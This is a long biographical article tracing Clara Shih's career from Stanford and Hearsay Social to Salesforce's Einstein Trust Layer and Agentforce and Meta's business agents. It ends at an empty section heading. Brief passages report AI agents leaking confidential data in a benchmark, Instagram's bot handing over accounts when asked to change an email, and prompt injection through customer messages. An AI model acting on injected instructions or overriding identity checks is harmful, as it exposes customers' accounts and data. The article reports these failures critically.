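# Clara Shih: a professional biography, from Stanford and Hearsay Social to Salesforce AI, Meta and the New Work Foundation

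## Education, first jobs, "The Facebook Era" and Hearsay Social (to 2020)

Clara Shih is an American software executive who co-founded Hearsay Social, a supplier of social-media software to insurers and banks. She later led artificial intelligence groups at Salesforce and Meta. She now directs the New Work Foundation, a nonprofit for young job seekers, and advises the Meta group she used to run, according to The Stanford Daily's *Former Salesforce AI CEO Clara Shih … urges students to embrace failure* (2026). Most public information about her career up to 2020 comes from her own talks and interviews, or from biographies that she and her employers supplied, but many of the dates and figures can be checked against company filings.

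### Stanford, Oxford and first jobs

Shih came to the United States from Hong Kong as a small child and later studied computer science at Stanford University. The Stanford Daily's class years indicate that she received her bachelor's degree in 2004 and her master's in 2005. Biographies from the company she founded say she ranked first in her subject, a claim without confirmation from Stanford. InsiderTrades' *Clara Shih net worth and biography* reposts one of these biographies, including the phrase "graduated #1".

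At Stanford, Shih joined the Mayfield Fellows, an entrepreneurship programme, as did Steve Garrity, her future business partner. The two had met in an introductory programming class, according to an essay by Shih that Sellers (2012) introduced for Fortune magazine in *Social media success Rx*. Shih then won a Marshall Scholarship, which pays for Americans to study in Britain. Stanford Magazine listed her among the 43 winners for 2005, each of whom would receive about $60,000 for two or three years at a university of their choice. She took a master's degree in internet studies at the Oxford Internet Institute.

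Shih told Stanford students in 2026 that every investment bank and consulting firm she applied to had turned her down, and that she "ended up" at Google before people considered it a prestigious employer. She had also done an internship at Microsoft. The firmest dates are in the *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2014) that Starbucks, whose board she later joined, sent to shareholders before its annual vote. It lists her as working in strategy and business operations at Google from 2004 to 2006 and at Salesforce from June 2006 to June 2009. The Google years overlap with her Stanford master's and her Oxford scholarship, so either she worked and studied at the same time for a while or someone rounded the dates. The statement, which used details supplied by the directors themselves, describes her time at Microsoft as a job as a software engineer rather than an internship.

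Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to keep customer records and run sales, marketing and support. Shih worked on the AppExchange, Salesforce's marketplace for add-on programs from other companies. Sources give her different titles there. She called herself a product marketing manager in an interview with LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman for *Be a painkiller and a vitamin*, an episode of the podcast Masters of Scale. Starbucks gave her title as product management director, and she described herself as "head of the AppExchange" in her 2012 essay. She could have been promoted during her three years there, so these titles need not conflict, but the only source for the most senior one is Shih herself.

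### Faceforce

In 2007 Facebook released an application programming interface (API), which let outside software read and use its data. Programmers used it for games and for sharing music and photos. According to CNNMoney's 2011 profile *The Protégée*, Shih wondered why nobody was using it for business. She told Hoffman that she had woken up one morning thinking Facebook was "like a CRM", except that the contact records were your friends and updated themselves.

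She had also seen some of the younger salespeople at Salesforce look customers up on Facebook before calling them, because a shared college or sport made a cold call more likely to succeed. Over a few weekends, Shih built a side project called Faceforce, later renamed Faceconnector, that automated these searches. The free program matched account and contact records in Salesforce with the same people's Facebook profiles, so a salesperson could see both before a call. When someone installed it, the news went out to their Facebook friends, and it spread this way among Salesforce administrators at customer companies.

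Shih has long described Faceforce as the first business application on Facebook. The claim appears in her 2012 essay, in the Starbucks proxy statement and, as "the first social business application", in HKU Business School's speaker profile, *Clara Shih*. The wording seems to come from Shih each time, so these sources don't independently confirm the claim. It may well be right, since Facebook's tools were only months old and few people were thinking about office software, but nobody has published a survey of the early applications that would settle it.

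Shih is also the only source for what happened next inside Salesforce, and her account has become more definite over the years. In the 2011 profile, she asked engineer friends at the company to build something with Facebook, and they told her they had never heard of it. In her Stanford eCorner lecture, *What No One Tells You About Entrepreneurship* (2024), she said she had tried to sell the idea internally, but many colleagues did not understand it and those who did thought it was a small idea. The Stanford Daily reported in 2026 that Salesforce had rejected her pitch for a social CRM product and that she left to build it herself. There was no visible falling-out. Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, wrote the foreword to her book, and the company hired her back in 2021.

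### "The Facebook Era"

Faceforce brought Shih invitations to speak to Salesforce customers. After one of the talks, a publisher in the audience asked whether she had thought of writing a book. *The Facebook Era* came out in 2009 and extended the idea behind the app to business in general. The idea was that online social networks change what a seller can know about a buyer and who does the work of finding it out.

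A salesperson's customer file goes stale unless somebody keeps updating it, whereas on a social network customers maintain their own entries and the network announces each change. The book's cover showed a Rolodex, the rotating desktop card file, with Facebook profiles as its cards. Hoffman gave his listeners the example of a customer who changes a status from "single" to "married". Every contact learns of it at once, including the seller, who would otherwise have had to hear the news and write it down. The change gives an insurance agent a reason to call and a better opening than a stranger's script. Shih drew a broader conclusion from such updates, saying after she researched the book that social media stood where the internet had stood fifteen years before. In 2007 she had predicted that every business application would be social within five years.

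The method's weak point is consent, because a customer who announces a wedding to friends may not want the news in a company's sales records. Hoffman, who admired the book, said the Rolodex picture raised reasonable questions about which Facebook data should stay out of a company's files. The method also depends on the networks continuing to let outside software read their users' profiles. This dependence became a problem for Shih's own company within a year or so.

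The book did well, though it is unclear how well. CNNMoney reported that Harvard Business School had put it on its curriculum, and supplied biographies have turned that into "a marketing textbook at Harvard Business School". Shih called it a New York Times bestseller in her 2012 essay, but the Hong Kong profile calls it a "New York Times-featured bestseller", which could describe a book that the newspaper featured but that never reached its list. The book helped her career more through its readers than its sales, bringing her into contact with Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, who became her mentor. A sequel, *The Social Business Imperative*, followed in 2016.

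### Hearsay: the product and who bought it

Shih called Garrity, who left his job at Microsoft and moved to the San Francisco Bay Area. They started in her apartment, worked for a time from a conference room at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, and incorporated in August 2009 as Hearsay Labs. Shih was chief executive and Garrity chief technology officer. The company changed its legal name to Hearsay Social in March 2012, according to the audited accounts in Yext's *Form 8-K/A* (2024). It later did business as Hearsay Systems, and Yext eventually bought it.

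The name Hearsay describes the product's two parts. The "hear" part scanned what a salesperson's contacts posted on Facebook, Twitter and LinkedIn, using natural language processing (software that analyses ordinary text) to pick out events that mattered for a sale, such as a change of surname, a baby, or a photograph of a new house. Salespeople with several hundred contacts could not read all these posts themselves. The "say" part used predictions to suggest when to get in touch and what to write. It also offered articles and posts that salespeople could share to look knowledgeable, so that clients would come to them.

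The founders were convinced that estate agents would want the product. They rang every property company they knew of, sponsored trade shows and pressed it on friends in the business, who were too polite to criticise it. No one called back, Shih said in the Stanford lecture. Then an insurance executive at a property trade show took an interest, kept calling, and issued a formal request for bids written with Hearsay in mind. The first contract was worth $500,000, and others of $1 million, $3 million and $5 million followed. Within a few years, by her account, Hearsay had sold to almost every insurance company in North America.

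She gave Hoffman a rougher version, in which Hearsay first sold to individuals, including estate agents, Avon sellers and insurance agents, who each posted a cheque for $50 a month. It became popular with the insurance agents, and within months their head offices wrote to Hearsay demanding that it stop, because industry rules kept their agents off LinkedIn and Facebook. The founders were about to give up on insurance when they realised they could sell the head offices a product that complied with the rules, in far larger contracts. Both stories can be true, since one insurer may have courted the company while others threatened it, but the second better explains why the product changed.

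What the rules required in practice became clear on a sales visit to Boston in 2010. The founders were presenting the prediction software to a large financial firm when the woman across the table interrupted to ask whether they could increase the file storage on her laptop. She turned it round, and the screen was covered in overlapping screenshots. American securities rules oblige firms to supervise what their salespeople tell clients and prospects; the Securities and Exchange Commission writes some of them, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices brokers, writes others. Her job was to open the LinkedIn and Twitter profiles of 2,000 financial advisers every day, photograph each one and file the image. (At ten seconds a profile, on two networks, that comes to eleven hours, so the number has perhaps improved with age.)

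The founders saw that software could use Twitter's and Facebook's APIs to collect the posts and do her filing automatically. LinkedIn had no API for outsiders. Shih and Garrity argued to LinkedIn that without one it would lose all of financial services and every other regulated industry, and LinkedIn agreed to build it.

Record-keeping made the product necessary for banks, because a bank whose advisers posted without supervision was breaking the rules every day. The suggestions about what to say to clients were less pressing, since an adviser might enjoy them and still forget to use them. Shih described the difference to Hoffman with the Silicon Valley cliché of a vitamin and a painkiller. She added that the usual start-up method of releasing a rough first version would not work, because a firm that followed the rules 90 per cent of the time would still be breaking them. Hearsay kept the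 prediction tools and sold them with the archive.

Hearsay narrowed its focus to finance gradually. Early on, when it had no money, the company turned down an invitation from Coca-Cola to bid for a brand-marketing contract, Shih said in Sequoia Capital's *Meet Clara*, a 2020 interview. But in January 2012 she was still describing Hearsay as software for retailers as well as financial firms, or for any company with many local branches. It later dropped its customers outside finance, although some asked to stay even if Hearsay ignored their requests. Shih thought it was wrong to keep taking money from people the company had no plans to help.

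Within finance, the product expanded to other channels. Caroline Feeney, an executive at the insurer Prudential, asked over coffee why Hearsay did not cover text messages when that was what her advisers actually used, and by 2024 texting was the fastest-growing product line. Hearsay also ran advisers' local websites and gave them a business telephone line that kept the records regulators wanted. Marshall Scholars' *Clara Shih* puts the number of users at more than 150,000 advisers and agents, though the figure reads like one from a company biography.

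One incident from this period anticipates her later work. At a bank where 10,000 advisers texted clients through Hearsay, a client wrote that his father had died, and his adviser called at once to reassure him about the family trust. The bank's marketing system had no record of this and sent him its routine email offering to refinance his mortgage. Shih told Hoffman that connecting sales, service and marketing systems would occupy the business software industry for the next decade.

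### The Starbucks board

In December 2011, when Hearsay was two years old, Starbucks appointed Shih to its board. She was 29 and took the seat Sandberg was giving up. Shih said in the Sequoia interview that Sandberg had recommended her and that Howard Schultz, the Starbucks chief executive, had read *The Facebook Era*.

Schultz said in the announcement, carried in The Shelby Report's *Shih Appointed to Starbucks Board of Directors* (2011), that Starbucks wanted Shih for her knowledge of social media. Sellers (2011), in *The 29-year-old newcomer to Starbucks’ board*, wrote that most Fortune 500 boards were desperate for the same expertise. Primack (2011), in *Coffee talk with the newest Starbucks board member*, saw the appointment as also adding youth to the board. Shih's board work was broader than social media, beginning with the committee that nominates directors and oversees governance.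 By the 2013 financial year, she also sat on the compensation committee and on a subcommittee that decided performance-based pay for executives.

Several biographies list Shih's Starbucks board seat after she had left it, including the one Stanford published with her 2024 lecture. She appears in Starbucks' *Board of Directors*, a set of biographies updated in October 2022, but is not among the eight nominees in the company's *Definitive Additional Proxy Soliciting Materials* (2023) for the annual meeting of 23 March 2023. Starbucks' *Board of Directors and Committee Lists* (2023), dated 1 October, also omits her. HubSpot, a software company whose board she joined in 2025, correctly gives her Starbucks term as 2011 to 2023 in its biography, *Clara Shih*.

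### Growth, overreach and sale

Hearsay raised $21 million in its first two years, mostly from the venture firms Sequoia and New Enterprise Associates. The audited accounts match this total, listing preferred shares of $3 million and $18 million from the first two rounds. A third round added $30 million. There was also a $10 million series labelled "CRM", Salesforce's stock ticker, which suggests but does not prove that Salesforce was the buyer. In all, investors put in about $61 million.

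Shih wrote in 2012 that Hearsay had more than 60 employees and had been cash-flow positive in 2010, its first year of operation, but by the end of 2023 it had accumulated losses of $89.0 million. In 2023 it had revenue of $60.5 million and a net loss of $10.2 million, and it spent more on product development ($23.8 million) than on sales and marketing. The Stanford Daily reported that Hearsay "grew to $70 million in revenue" but did not give a year. That number may be for a different year or calculated differently, but the audited 2023 figure is safer to quote.

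Shih has said that the founders caused some of the trouble themselves. About seven years in, Hearsay had sold to so many of the insurers and banks on its list that it looked for growth elsewhere, and it expanded from a single product by adding three new lines at once. This spread the company too thin, and it did not fix the problem until "a few years later". In the Stanford lecture, Shih also described smaller failures. When the staff grew too large for her to know everyone, she tried to lead by broadcast message. People whom the company had never properly introduced to its values began to interview and hire others, and the culture, she said, went "a little sideways". She responded with breakfasts for each group of new employees. This problem is common in growing firms, but it is relevant to her departure because she came to think she was not suited to running several hundred people through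 layers of managers.

The pandemic hastened Shih's decision to step down as Hearsay's chief executive. She had travelled every week for years, and when travel stopped in March 2020, she found that she preferred being at home. That September she handed the post to the company's chief operating officer and became executive chair. She called the choice agonising and said that people around her misunderstood it. According to the dates Starbucks gives, she returned to Salesforce four months later.

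Shih was still on Hearsay's board in 2024, the year the company was sold. Yext, which helps companies with many branches manage how they appear online, announced in June that it would pay $125 million, with up to $95 million more if the business met performance targets. The $125 million was about twice Hearsay's 2023 revenue. Hearsay's cash had halved during 2023, from $25.2 million to $12.7 million, though its management stated in the accounts that it had enough to meet its needs for at least another year. Yext completed the purchase on 1 August (Yext, 2024). In its quarterly report that December, it put the total consideration at $180.3 million, according to a machine-written summary published by Quartz. That figure is higher than the sum Yext paid on the day because it includes contingent payments and the employee share awards that Yext took over.

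## Salesforce: Service Cloud, generative AI and Agentforce (2021–2024)

### Running Service Cloud

Salesforce hired Shih back to run Service Cloud, its customer support product line. Companies use it to collect customers' questions from phone, email and chat, and to show support staff the right records while they answer. Before generative AI, much of support work was searching for information. Shih described the process in *Approaching generative AI with a beginner’s mindset*, a 2024 interview with McKinsey, a consulting firm that has a long-standing alliance with Salesforce. She said a support worker had to match the customer's setup and warranty to the right help article, then copy and reformat the answer while the customer waited.

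Shih said in her Stanford lecture that she had told Salesforce she would be a poor fit. She had never run such a big business, and all she knew of customer service came from building Hearsay's support team. She told VentureBeat in early 2024 that she took the job to learn how to run a business at scale.

Shih took over Service Cloud in February 2021, according to press reports. She remembers about six months of uncertainty between Hearsay and the new job. HubSpot dates her senior posts at Salesforce from 2020, which looks like rounding.

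Shih told the Stanford students that Service Cloud was a $5 billion business when she took it over and had since grown to $8 billion a year. Both figures match Salesforce's accounts. A speaker biography on the conference site of the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, credits her with growing Service Cloud into "the company's largest product line at $10B in annual revenue", which the accounts do not support. The table gives subscription and support revenue in millions of dollars, from the annual results in Salesforce (2021), Salesforce (2025) and Salesforce's *RPO Exceeds $72B, Up 14% Y/Y; $15B OCF* (2026).

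| Year to 31 January | Service | Sales | Platform and other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5,377 | 5,191 | 6,275 |
| 2024 | 8,245 | 7,580 | 6,611 |
| 2025 | 9,054 | 8,322 | 7,247 |
| 2026 | 9,818 | 9,028 | 8,882 |

Salesforce's annual service revenue had not reached $10 billion by January 2026, more than a year after Shih left the company. Service revenue was $2.53 billion in the quarter ending that month, so the $10 billion figure is correct as an annual rate, but for a period when she was at Meta.

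Service was Salesforce's "largest product line" in Shih's later years there, but it was already close when she arrived. It was ahead of Sales and behind only "Platform and other", which included about $1.5 billion from Tableau, a data-analysis company Salesforce had bought in 2019. Without Tableau, Service would already have been the largest. Over the next three years it grew by a solid 53 per cent, faster than Sales (46 per cent) but slower than Salesforce's total subscription revenue (63 per cent), which the purchase of the messaging service Slack had inflated.

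### From a Gucci pilot to a new division

Shih first heard of large language models, AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt, in November 2021, at a meeting in Salesforce Tower with a delegation from the fashion house Gucci. She told VentureBeat that Gucci wanted help for its customer service advisers but did not believe in chatbots. After she went through Salesforce's existing products, the company's chief scientist, Silvio Savarese, demonstrated CodeGen, a language model his researchers had been working on. Shih thought it sounded like fiction and wondered whether Gucci would believe it, but Gucci agreed to a trial.

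OpenAI released ChatGPT a year later. Shih said she went from begging for meetings about customer service AI to having a dozen a day, including on weekends. In March 2023 Salesforce announced Einstein GPT, which combined its own models with others, including OpenAI's. Gucci was the first pilot customer. Shih told people who asked how Salesforce had built it in three months that the work had taken fifteen. She said AI coaching had turned Gucci's service staff into sellers because they no longer needed months of training to talk about the products, but she gave no sales figures.

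Salesforce made Shih chief executive of a new organisation, Salesforce AI, that spring. VentureBeat dates the appointment to March, though the usual date is May. She compared the group to a start-up inside a company of 70,000 people. The group built the safety filters and the connection to language models once, as a shared service, so that the sales, service, marketing and Slack teams did not each have to build their own.

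She took the three stages of her plan from the business writer Geoffrey Moore. The first was to ship something useful quickly, so her team went through each department looking for dull tasks that AI could do 80 per cent of. The second was to rebuild each Salesforce product around AI. The third was to experiment, for example with small models for a single subject.

The first products reached customers in summer 2023, months after the announcement. One used a company's approved help articles to draft replies to customer emails and chats. Shih told McKinsey that it cut the average time to resolve a support case by 10 to 20 per cent "across industries and geographies". She cited no study, but the number is modest enough to be believable.

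In early March 2024 Salesforce released Prompt Builder, which let companies write and adjust the instructions sent to a model, and Einstein Copilot, an assistant that worked across Salesforce's applications. Larger companies could also use Model Builder to fine-tune a model or connect their own. Shih noticed that companies moving from trials to everyday use often found they did not need the most expensive model and trained smaller ones to save money.

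### How the Einstein Trust Layer handles a request

Shih's main argument for buying AI from Salesforce was that companies could trust it with their data. She told the Stanford audience that no company she had met was comfortable letting "random AIs" train on its customer records. Salesforce addressed this concern with the Einstein Trust Layer, a set of safeguards between a company's data and the language model that processes it.

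Suppose a customer writes to a coffee machine maker that her new machine leaks and she wants a replacement. The software looks up her order, her warranty and the company's article on leaks. It searches with the permissions of the support worker on the case, so the model does not receive records that the worker could not open. The software then puts what it finds into a prompt, along with her message and the company's instructions. Engineers call this grounding, because the model works from the company's own documents and not only from what it learned in training.

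Before the prompt leaves Salesforce, the software masks details such as her name and phone number with placeholders. A gateway passes the prompt to the model, which may belong to an outside company such as OpenAI. The provider has promised not to keep the prompt or the reply. When the draft comes back, the software restores her name and a filter checks the text for offensive language. The support worker sees the draft with citations to its sources and can correct it before sending. An audit trail records the exchange so the company can investigate complaints.

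Masking can hide information that an agent needs, such as the buyer's email address when the agent is asked to look up an order by email. According to Salesforce's help pages in 2025, masking was switched off for agents, although companies could still use it for features such as suggested replies. With masking off, personal details reach the model provider, and their protection there depends on the provider's promise.

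The layer protects best against leaks, but even that depends on the company having set its permissions sensibly, and the promise not to keep data is a contract term that the customer can't easily check. The layer is weaker against invented answers. Grounding makes them less likely and citations make them easier to catch, but a model can misread a correct article, and an out-of-date article will produce a wrong answer with a citation attached. The filter should stop an insult but will probably miss a polite reply that treats one group of customers worse than another. The woman's own message also goes into the prompt. An attacker could use such a message to give the model instructions, and no filter catches every attempt.

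Shih acknowledged that AI still posed risks, which she grouped for McKinsey as "four Ds": data privacy, disinformation, discrimination and displacement (lost jobs). She also expected unforeseen risks to emerge, as they had with the internet and cybersecurity. The Trust Layer helps somewhat with data privacy and a little with discrimination.

### Agentforce

An AI agent is a language model set up to use software tools to carry out a task in several steps. A copilot could draft a reply to the woman with the leaking machine, while an agent could check her warranty, order the replacement and tell her when it would arrive.

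In autumn 2024, Salesforce launched Agentforce, a platform for building AI agents on top of a company's existing Salesforce applications. In ordinary business software, programmers write the rules for what happens next. Shih told McKinsey that language models could take over this work, with staff describing the rules in plain language. She imagined agents with different specialities and data working together, with people "always at the helm".

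It is hard to say how much of Agentforce was Shih's work. According to her speaker biography, she "led the development, launch, and monetization" of the product. She was in charge of Salesforce AI when Agentforce was built, but *Marc Benioff has declared a ‘hard pivot’ to autonomous AI agents* (Goldman, 2024) described a broader effort. Salesforce had bought Airkit, a start-up that made agents easy to build, in 2023, and Airkit's co-founder Adam Evans was in charge of product for the AI platform by 2024. Benioff was the public face of the launch and mentioned Agentforce 39 times on one earnings call. Shih left for Meta that same autumn, so nearly all the revenue came after her departure.

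Salesforce needed a success because its AI products had not lifted sales and, in May 2024, it had missed revenue expectations for the first time since 2006. Shih argued that it had an advantage over newer companies because it already held the data businesses need to use AI well. Heathrow Airport's experience gave her argument some support. Its marketing director, Peter Burns, told Goldman that the airport had spent five years joining up its services and websites, and that switching on Salesforce's generative AI was then fairly simple.

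Rishi Jaluria, an analyst at RBC Capital, told Goldman that the head start was not enough. He expected customers to keep Salesforce for now but buy a specialist's agent that could do things Salesforce's AI could not, and perhaps replace Salesforce altogether in five years.

Agentforce sales grew quickly from a small base. By the end of January 2025, Salesforce had closed 5,000 deals, more than 3,000 of them paid. A year later it reported 29,000 deals and $800 million in annual recurring revenue from the product, about 2 per cent of the company's revenue. Over the same year, growth in the Service line, where agents should matter most, slowed from 9 to 7 per cent after adjusting for exchange rates.

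More recent evidence is mixed. Salesforce's AI agents and features handled 7.2 billion tasks in one quarter of 2026, up from 4 billion in an earlier period, according to EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026). Salesforce decides what counts as a task, and it had restated the earlier number. In June, Salesforce (2026) agreed to pay about $3.6 billion for Fin, formerly Intercom, which makes an AI agent for customer service. Benioff said the purchase would add "powerful service agent capabilities" to Agentforce, which Salesforce had been selling for customer service for nearly two years. Salesforce's decision to buy Fin suggests Jaluria was right that specialists would build agents worth having.

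In autumn 2025, Salesforce added "Agentforce" to the names of all its main product lines, and Service Cloud became Agentforce Service. A year later, it removed the word from its top products, according to *Salesforce drops ‘Agentforce’ from product names* (Dina, 2026).

### Human review and later evidence on agents

Shih's customers asked first about trust, then about results, and then about how to help their staff adapt, which she thought was harder than the technology. Companies that had already organised their data had a huge advantage, and others were hurrying to catch up. She advised every office worker to learn how to write prompts and to be careful about what they typed into a model.

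Her assurance that people would stay in charge is harder to assess, because its meaning changed as the products did. With the 2023 features, a support worker read each draft before a customer saw it. An AI agent answers the customer directly, while a human supervises many conversations or takes over the difficult ones, so this arrangement relies much more on the model.

In 2025 Salesforce AI Research published CRMArena-Pro, a benchmark that tests AI agents on 19 kinds of task in customer service, sales and pricing. The agents worked in a simulated company built in Salesforce's own software and filled with invented records. In one version they received the whole request at once, while in the other they had to ask a simulated user for missing details, as support staff usually do.

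The leading agents completed about 58 per cent of tasks in the first version and about 35 per cent in the second. They did much better at following a set workflow, where the best exceeded 83 per cent. They did worst on confidentiality, showing almost no awareness that they should withhold sensitive information. Instructing them to withhold it helped, but they then completed fewer tasks.

CRMArena-Pro tests language models in a simulated company, not Agentforce itself, which businesses can configure with their own rules and limits on what an agent may do. The percentages are also out of date, because the models date from early 2025 and newer ones are far more capable. The drop between the two versions is still informative because it comes from the back-and-forth that makes support work difficult. The confidentiality result also supports Shih's approach of enforcing permissions outside the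 model, since a model cannot reveal a record it never received.

Salesforce's figures for its own help site look much better. By January 2025, Agentforce had handled 380,000 conversations there and resolved 84 per cent of them, while 2 per cent of requests needed a human. Some of the people in the remaining 14 per cent or so may have found the answer elsewhere, and others may have given up. Results also vary with the work. In its annual report for the year to January 2026, Salesforce presented Southwest Airlines as a success story. The airline receives 20 million requests a year, and its agent resolves 20 per cent of them without human help.

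### Support jobs

While selling these products, Shih said that automation would free people for better work. She told VentureBeat that the aim was to let a person "focus on higher order relationship building or problem solving". She told McKinsey that every job would change and that new ones would appear, as they had with the internet. She listed job displacement as a longer-term risk. In the same interview, she said that faster support meant companies "really can do more with less", which a chief financial officer might well have taken as a reason to employ fewer people.

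Salesforce itself became the best-known case. In late August 2025, Benioff said on the podcast The Logan Bartlett Show that he had cut the company's support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 "because I need less heads". ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support* quotes his reasoning that AI agents and human staff had each handled about 1.5 million customer conversations in the same period, with similar satisfaction scores. The comparison is weaker if the human staff were getting the harder questions, as one would expect.

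The remark caused an outcry, and Benioff was defending the decision within days (Mitchell, 2025, *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps*). The company did not withdraw the numbers, but it described the change more gently. A spokesperson said that Agentforce had reduced the number of support cases and that Salesforce no longer needed to "actively backfill support engineer roles", meaning to replace engineers who left (TechRepublic, *Salesforce ‘Needs Less Heads,’ So It Cut 4,000 Jobs*). Benioff had also said on the podcast that he was moving people into sales, where the company was short of staff (NewsNation, *AI has enabled Salesforce to slash 4K support roles*).

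Benioff's two figures do not separate the support workers who moved to sales from those who lost their jobs or left without being replaced, so 4,000 fewer support jobs does not mean 4,000 layoffs. The difference is important for judging Shih's prediction, since a support worker who becomes a salesperson is at least close to what she had in mind. It matters less to someone hoping to start a career in support, because the 4,000 jobs are gone either way.

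It is also hard to tell how much of the change was due to AI. TechRepublic reported that support costs had fallen 17 per cent since the start of 2025, much less than the 44 per cent fall in headcount, though the two figures may not cover the same period or staff. In August 2026, Salesforce laid off 133 people in Washington state and San Francisco, its third round of layoffs that year. Its official notices did not mention AI, but Benioff credited AI, according to Stan (2026), in *Salesforce cuts 133 more jobs in its third 2026 round*.

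Shih had left before these cuts, but she did not deny a connection to them. In August 2026 the journalist Casey Newton put the 9,000 and 5,000 figures to her in Platformer's *How AI agents "radicalized" a top Meta exec into quitting her job*. He asked whether the people building Agentforce and her later product at Meta had thought about companies hiring fewer people. She said it was "in the backs of our minds", but they were excited about what they were building. She had believed that support staff would use the software for routine tasks and have more time for complex problems and relationships. She said this had been "a little true, but primarily not been true". She gave no figures and was speaking about support work in general, not Salesforce's staff specifically.

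## Meta: the Business AI group and why she left it (2024–2026)

### A new group at an advertising company

Meta hired Shih in autumn 2024 to start a product group called Business AI. The Information reported on 14 November that she was leaving Salesforce, and five days later Axios' *Meta forms product group to build AI tools for businesses* (2024) broke the news of the group. HubSpot dates her start at Meta to October, but November is the safer date because press reports from the time agree on it.

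As vice-president of business AI, Shih had to build AI tools for the 200 million businesses that use Meta's apps and persuade those businesses to adopt them. Meta makes nearly all its money from advertising, which brought in $59.4 billion of its $60.8 billion revenue in one quarter of 2026, according to Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). Until Shih arrived, most of Meta's AI for businesses helped them make and place adverts. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, estimated that businesses using one such tool, an image generator, got 7 per cent more conversions (sales or other results an advertiser wants).

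When an advert brings a customer into a chat with a small shop, the person who has to reply is often the owner, who may be busy or asleep. If software answers and makes the sale, the advert is worth more to the shop, which then has a reason to buy another. Meta had reasoned this way before it had AI tools to offer. In 2019 David Fischer, then its chief revenue officer, told Axios that free tools would help businesses grow and that some of those businesses would "advertise in time".

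Shih said the group would make advanced AI available to every business, and that businesses wanting to use it "often don't know where to begin". This was a different problem from the one she had worked on at Salesforce, because a corner shop has no staff to write prompts and set permissions, as Salesforce's large customers did.

The Information reported that she staffed the group with Meta veterans. Her direct reports had worked on business messaging, Facebook Marketplace, and Workplace, an office collaboration product that Meta was closing. Meta assigned another executive, Justin Osofsky, to plan how to bring its language model, Llama, to market.

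When Shih founded the group, its first product already existed. Meta had launched a business chatbot on Facebook in September 2024, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hires Salesforce's CEO Of AI Clara Shih*. The chatbot gave users information about a company's products and services, and Shih's job was to develop similar tools and make money from them.

### What a business agent does

Meta now calls the product Meta Business Agent. A customer might message a bicycle shop on WhatsApp at midnight to ask whether a certain bicycle comes in her size. As at Salesforce, the AI model needs facts from the business, such as the shop's product list, prices and delivery terms. With those, the agent can answer the question, recommend a different bicycle or deal with a problem from an earlier order. To reserve the bicycle and take payment, it also needs access to the shop's stock and payment systems.

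The car rental company Movida, which has nearly 400 locations in Brazil, uses its agent in this fuller way. The agent handles vehicle selection, pricing and payment in a single WhatsApp conversation, and a returning customer can finish a booking in as few as three messages. Movida reported that in one month the agent resolved 85 per cent of conversations without human help. In the rest, either an employee stepped in or the customer left without an answer.

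Daily bookings through WhatsApp were 44 per cent higher than in the same period a year earlier. Some of those customers might otherwise have booked on Movida's website, and WhatsApp bookings may have been growing anyway. Meta chose this example to present to its investors, so it is unlikely to be typical.

Larger companies got their own version in July 2026, with controls for setting rules and measuring results. Meta is also building features that summarise an agent's conversations for the owner and identify what customers are asking for. Zuckerberg said agents would later suggest ways to grow and offer "competitive intelligence". He wants Meta to eventually offer a "business-in-a-box" service that can help someone start and run a whole company on its platforms.

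### Use and revenue

Meta made the agents available worldwide on WhatsApp and Messenger in the second quarter of 2026 and was adding Instagram at the end of July. By then, more than 1 million businesses were using them each week to talk to customers or complete sales. That was a quick start so soon after the worldwide release, but it was about 0.5 per cent of the 200 million businesses that Meta counted on its apps in 2024. Nine times as many small businesses were using its AI tools to make adverts.

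Much of the growth seems to have come after Shih stepped down as head of the group. Weekly conversations with the agents rose from 1 million to more than 10 million, according to a machine-written summary of Meta's early 2026 results on the site Belcourt, and the service was still free.

In July 2026 Zuckerberg described the pricing as a mix of subscriptions and charges based on volume. He expected more of it to work like the pricing of Meta's adverts, with businesses paying only when Meta gets them results. That would suit a small shop that can't afford an experiment, although the shop and Meta would have to agree on which sales the agent had caused.

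Meta does not publish the agents' revenue separately. Its apps' non-advertising revenue reached $1 billion in the second quarter, less than 2 per cent of their total, and came mostly from paid WhatsApp messages and subscriptions. The agents could have earned only part of that, so any larger benefit to Meta so far would have to come through advertising.

### Privacy and security

The link with advertising also raises a privacy question. An employee told The Information that Meta had suggested to businesses that a chatbot on its apps could help it target their adverts better. A customer who asks a pharmacy's chatbot about a rash may not expect the conversation to affect which adverts she sees. Shih's first book had raised the same problem of consent.

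Zuckerberg told investors that Meta planned to make strong privacy and security "a fundamental part" of its agents. He cited an incognito mode that prevents even Meta from seeing a conversation, but it covers chats with Meta's own assistant, not a shop's agent. He also did not explain where the "competitive intelligence" would come from. Competing shops will use the same service, and each will want to know that Meta is not passing its customers' questions to the others.

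A failure at Instagram in 2026 showed the risk of letting an AI agent change records. Gergely's *Meta wanted to reduce teams by 60% because of AI* describes how anyone could take over an account by asking an AI bot to replace its email address. Barack Obama's account was among those at risk. The bot was Instagram's own, not a Business AI agent, but a shop's agent that can change orders or issue refunds also needs a customer identity check that the model cannot override.

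### What Shih saw in autumn 2025

While her group was selling agents to other companies, Shih was also using them for the group's own work. Under the old way of developing a product, she told Platformer, someone had an idea, researchers interviewed users, and designers drew mock-ups. The team then turned these into a requirements document and passed it to front-end, back-end and machine-learning engineers to build.

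With agents, one or two people could come up with the idea and make a working prototype by "vibe coding" (describing software in plain language and letting a model write it). They then tested the prototype on real and simulated users. Another team, "much leaner" than before, still built the finished product.

Shih said she was under extreme pressure to deliver and looked for other slow processes to speed up in this way, including marketing, distribution and privacy policy. Experts still reviewed the results, but work that had taken ten days now took minutes. She took down advertisements for entry-level jobs because she could use AI instead. *‘You feel radicalized’* (Angelo, 2026) reported that she had seen agents match and sometimes surpass some of her top employees on several tasks.

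Her account is useful because she made the hiring decisions herself, and few executives have admitted to withdrawing junior jobs for this reason. But when Newton asked her which task she had watched, she described the whole development process, and she has not said how many postings she removed or how anyone compared the agents with her staff. She was also promoting a nonprofit founded on the story's conclusion when she told it. None of this makes her account untrue, but it is one manager's experience in a new group, and new groups have fewer old systems to maintain than the rest of a company like Meta.

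### Meta's plan to replace staff with agents

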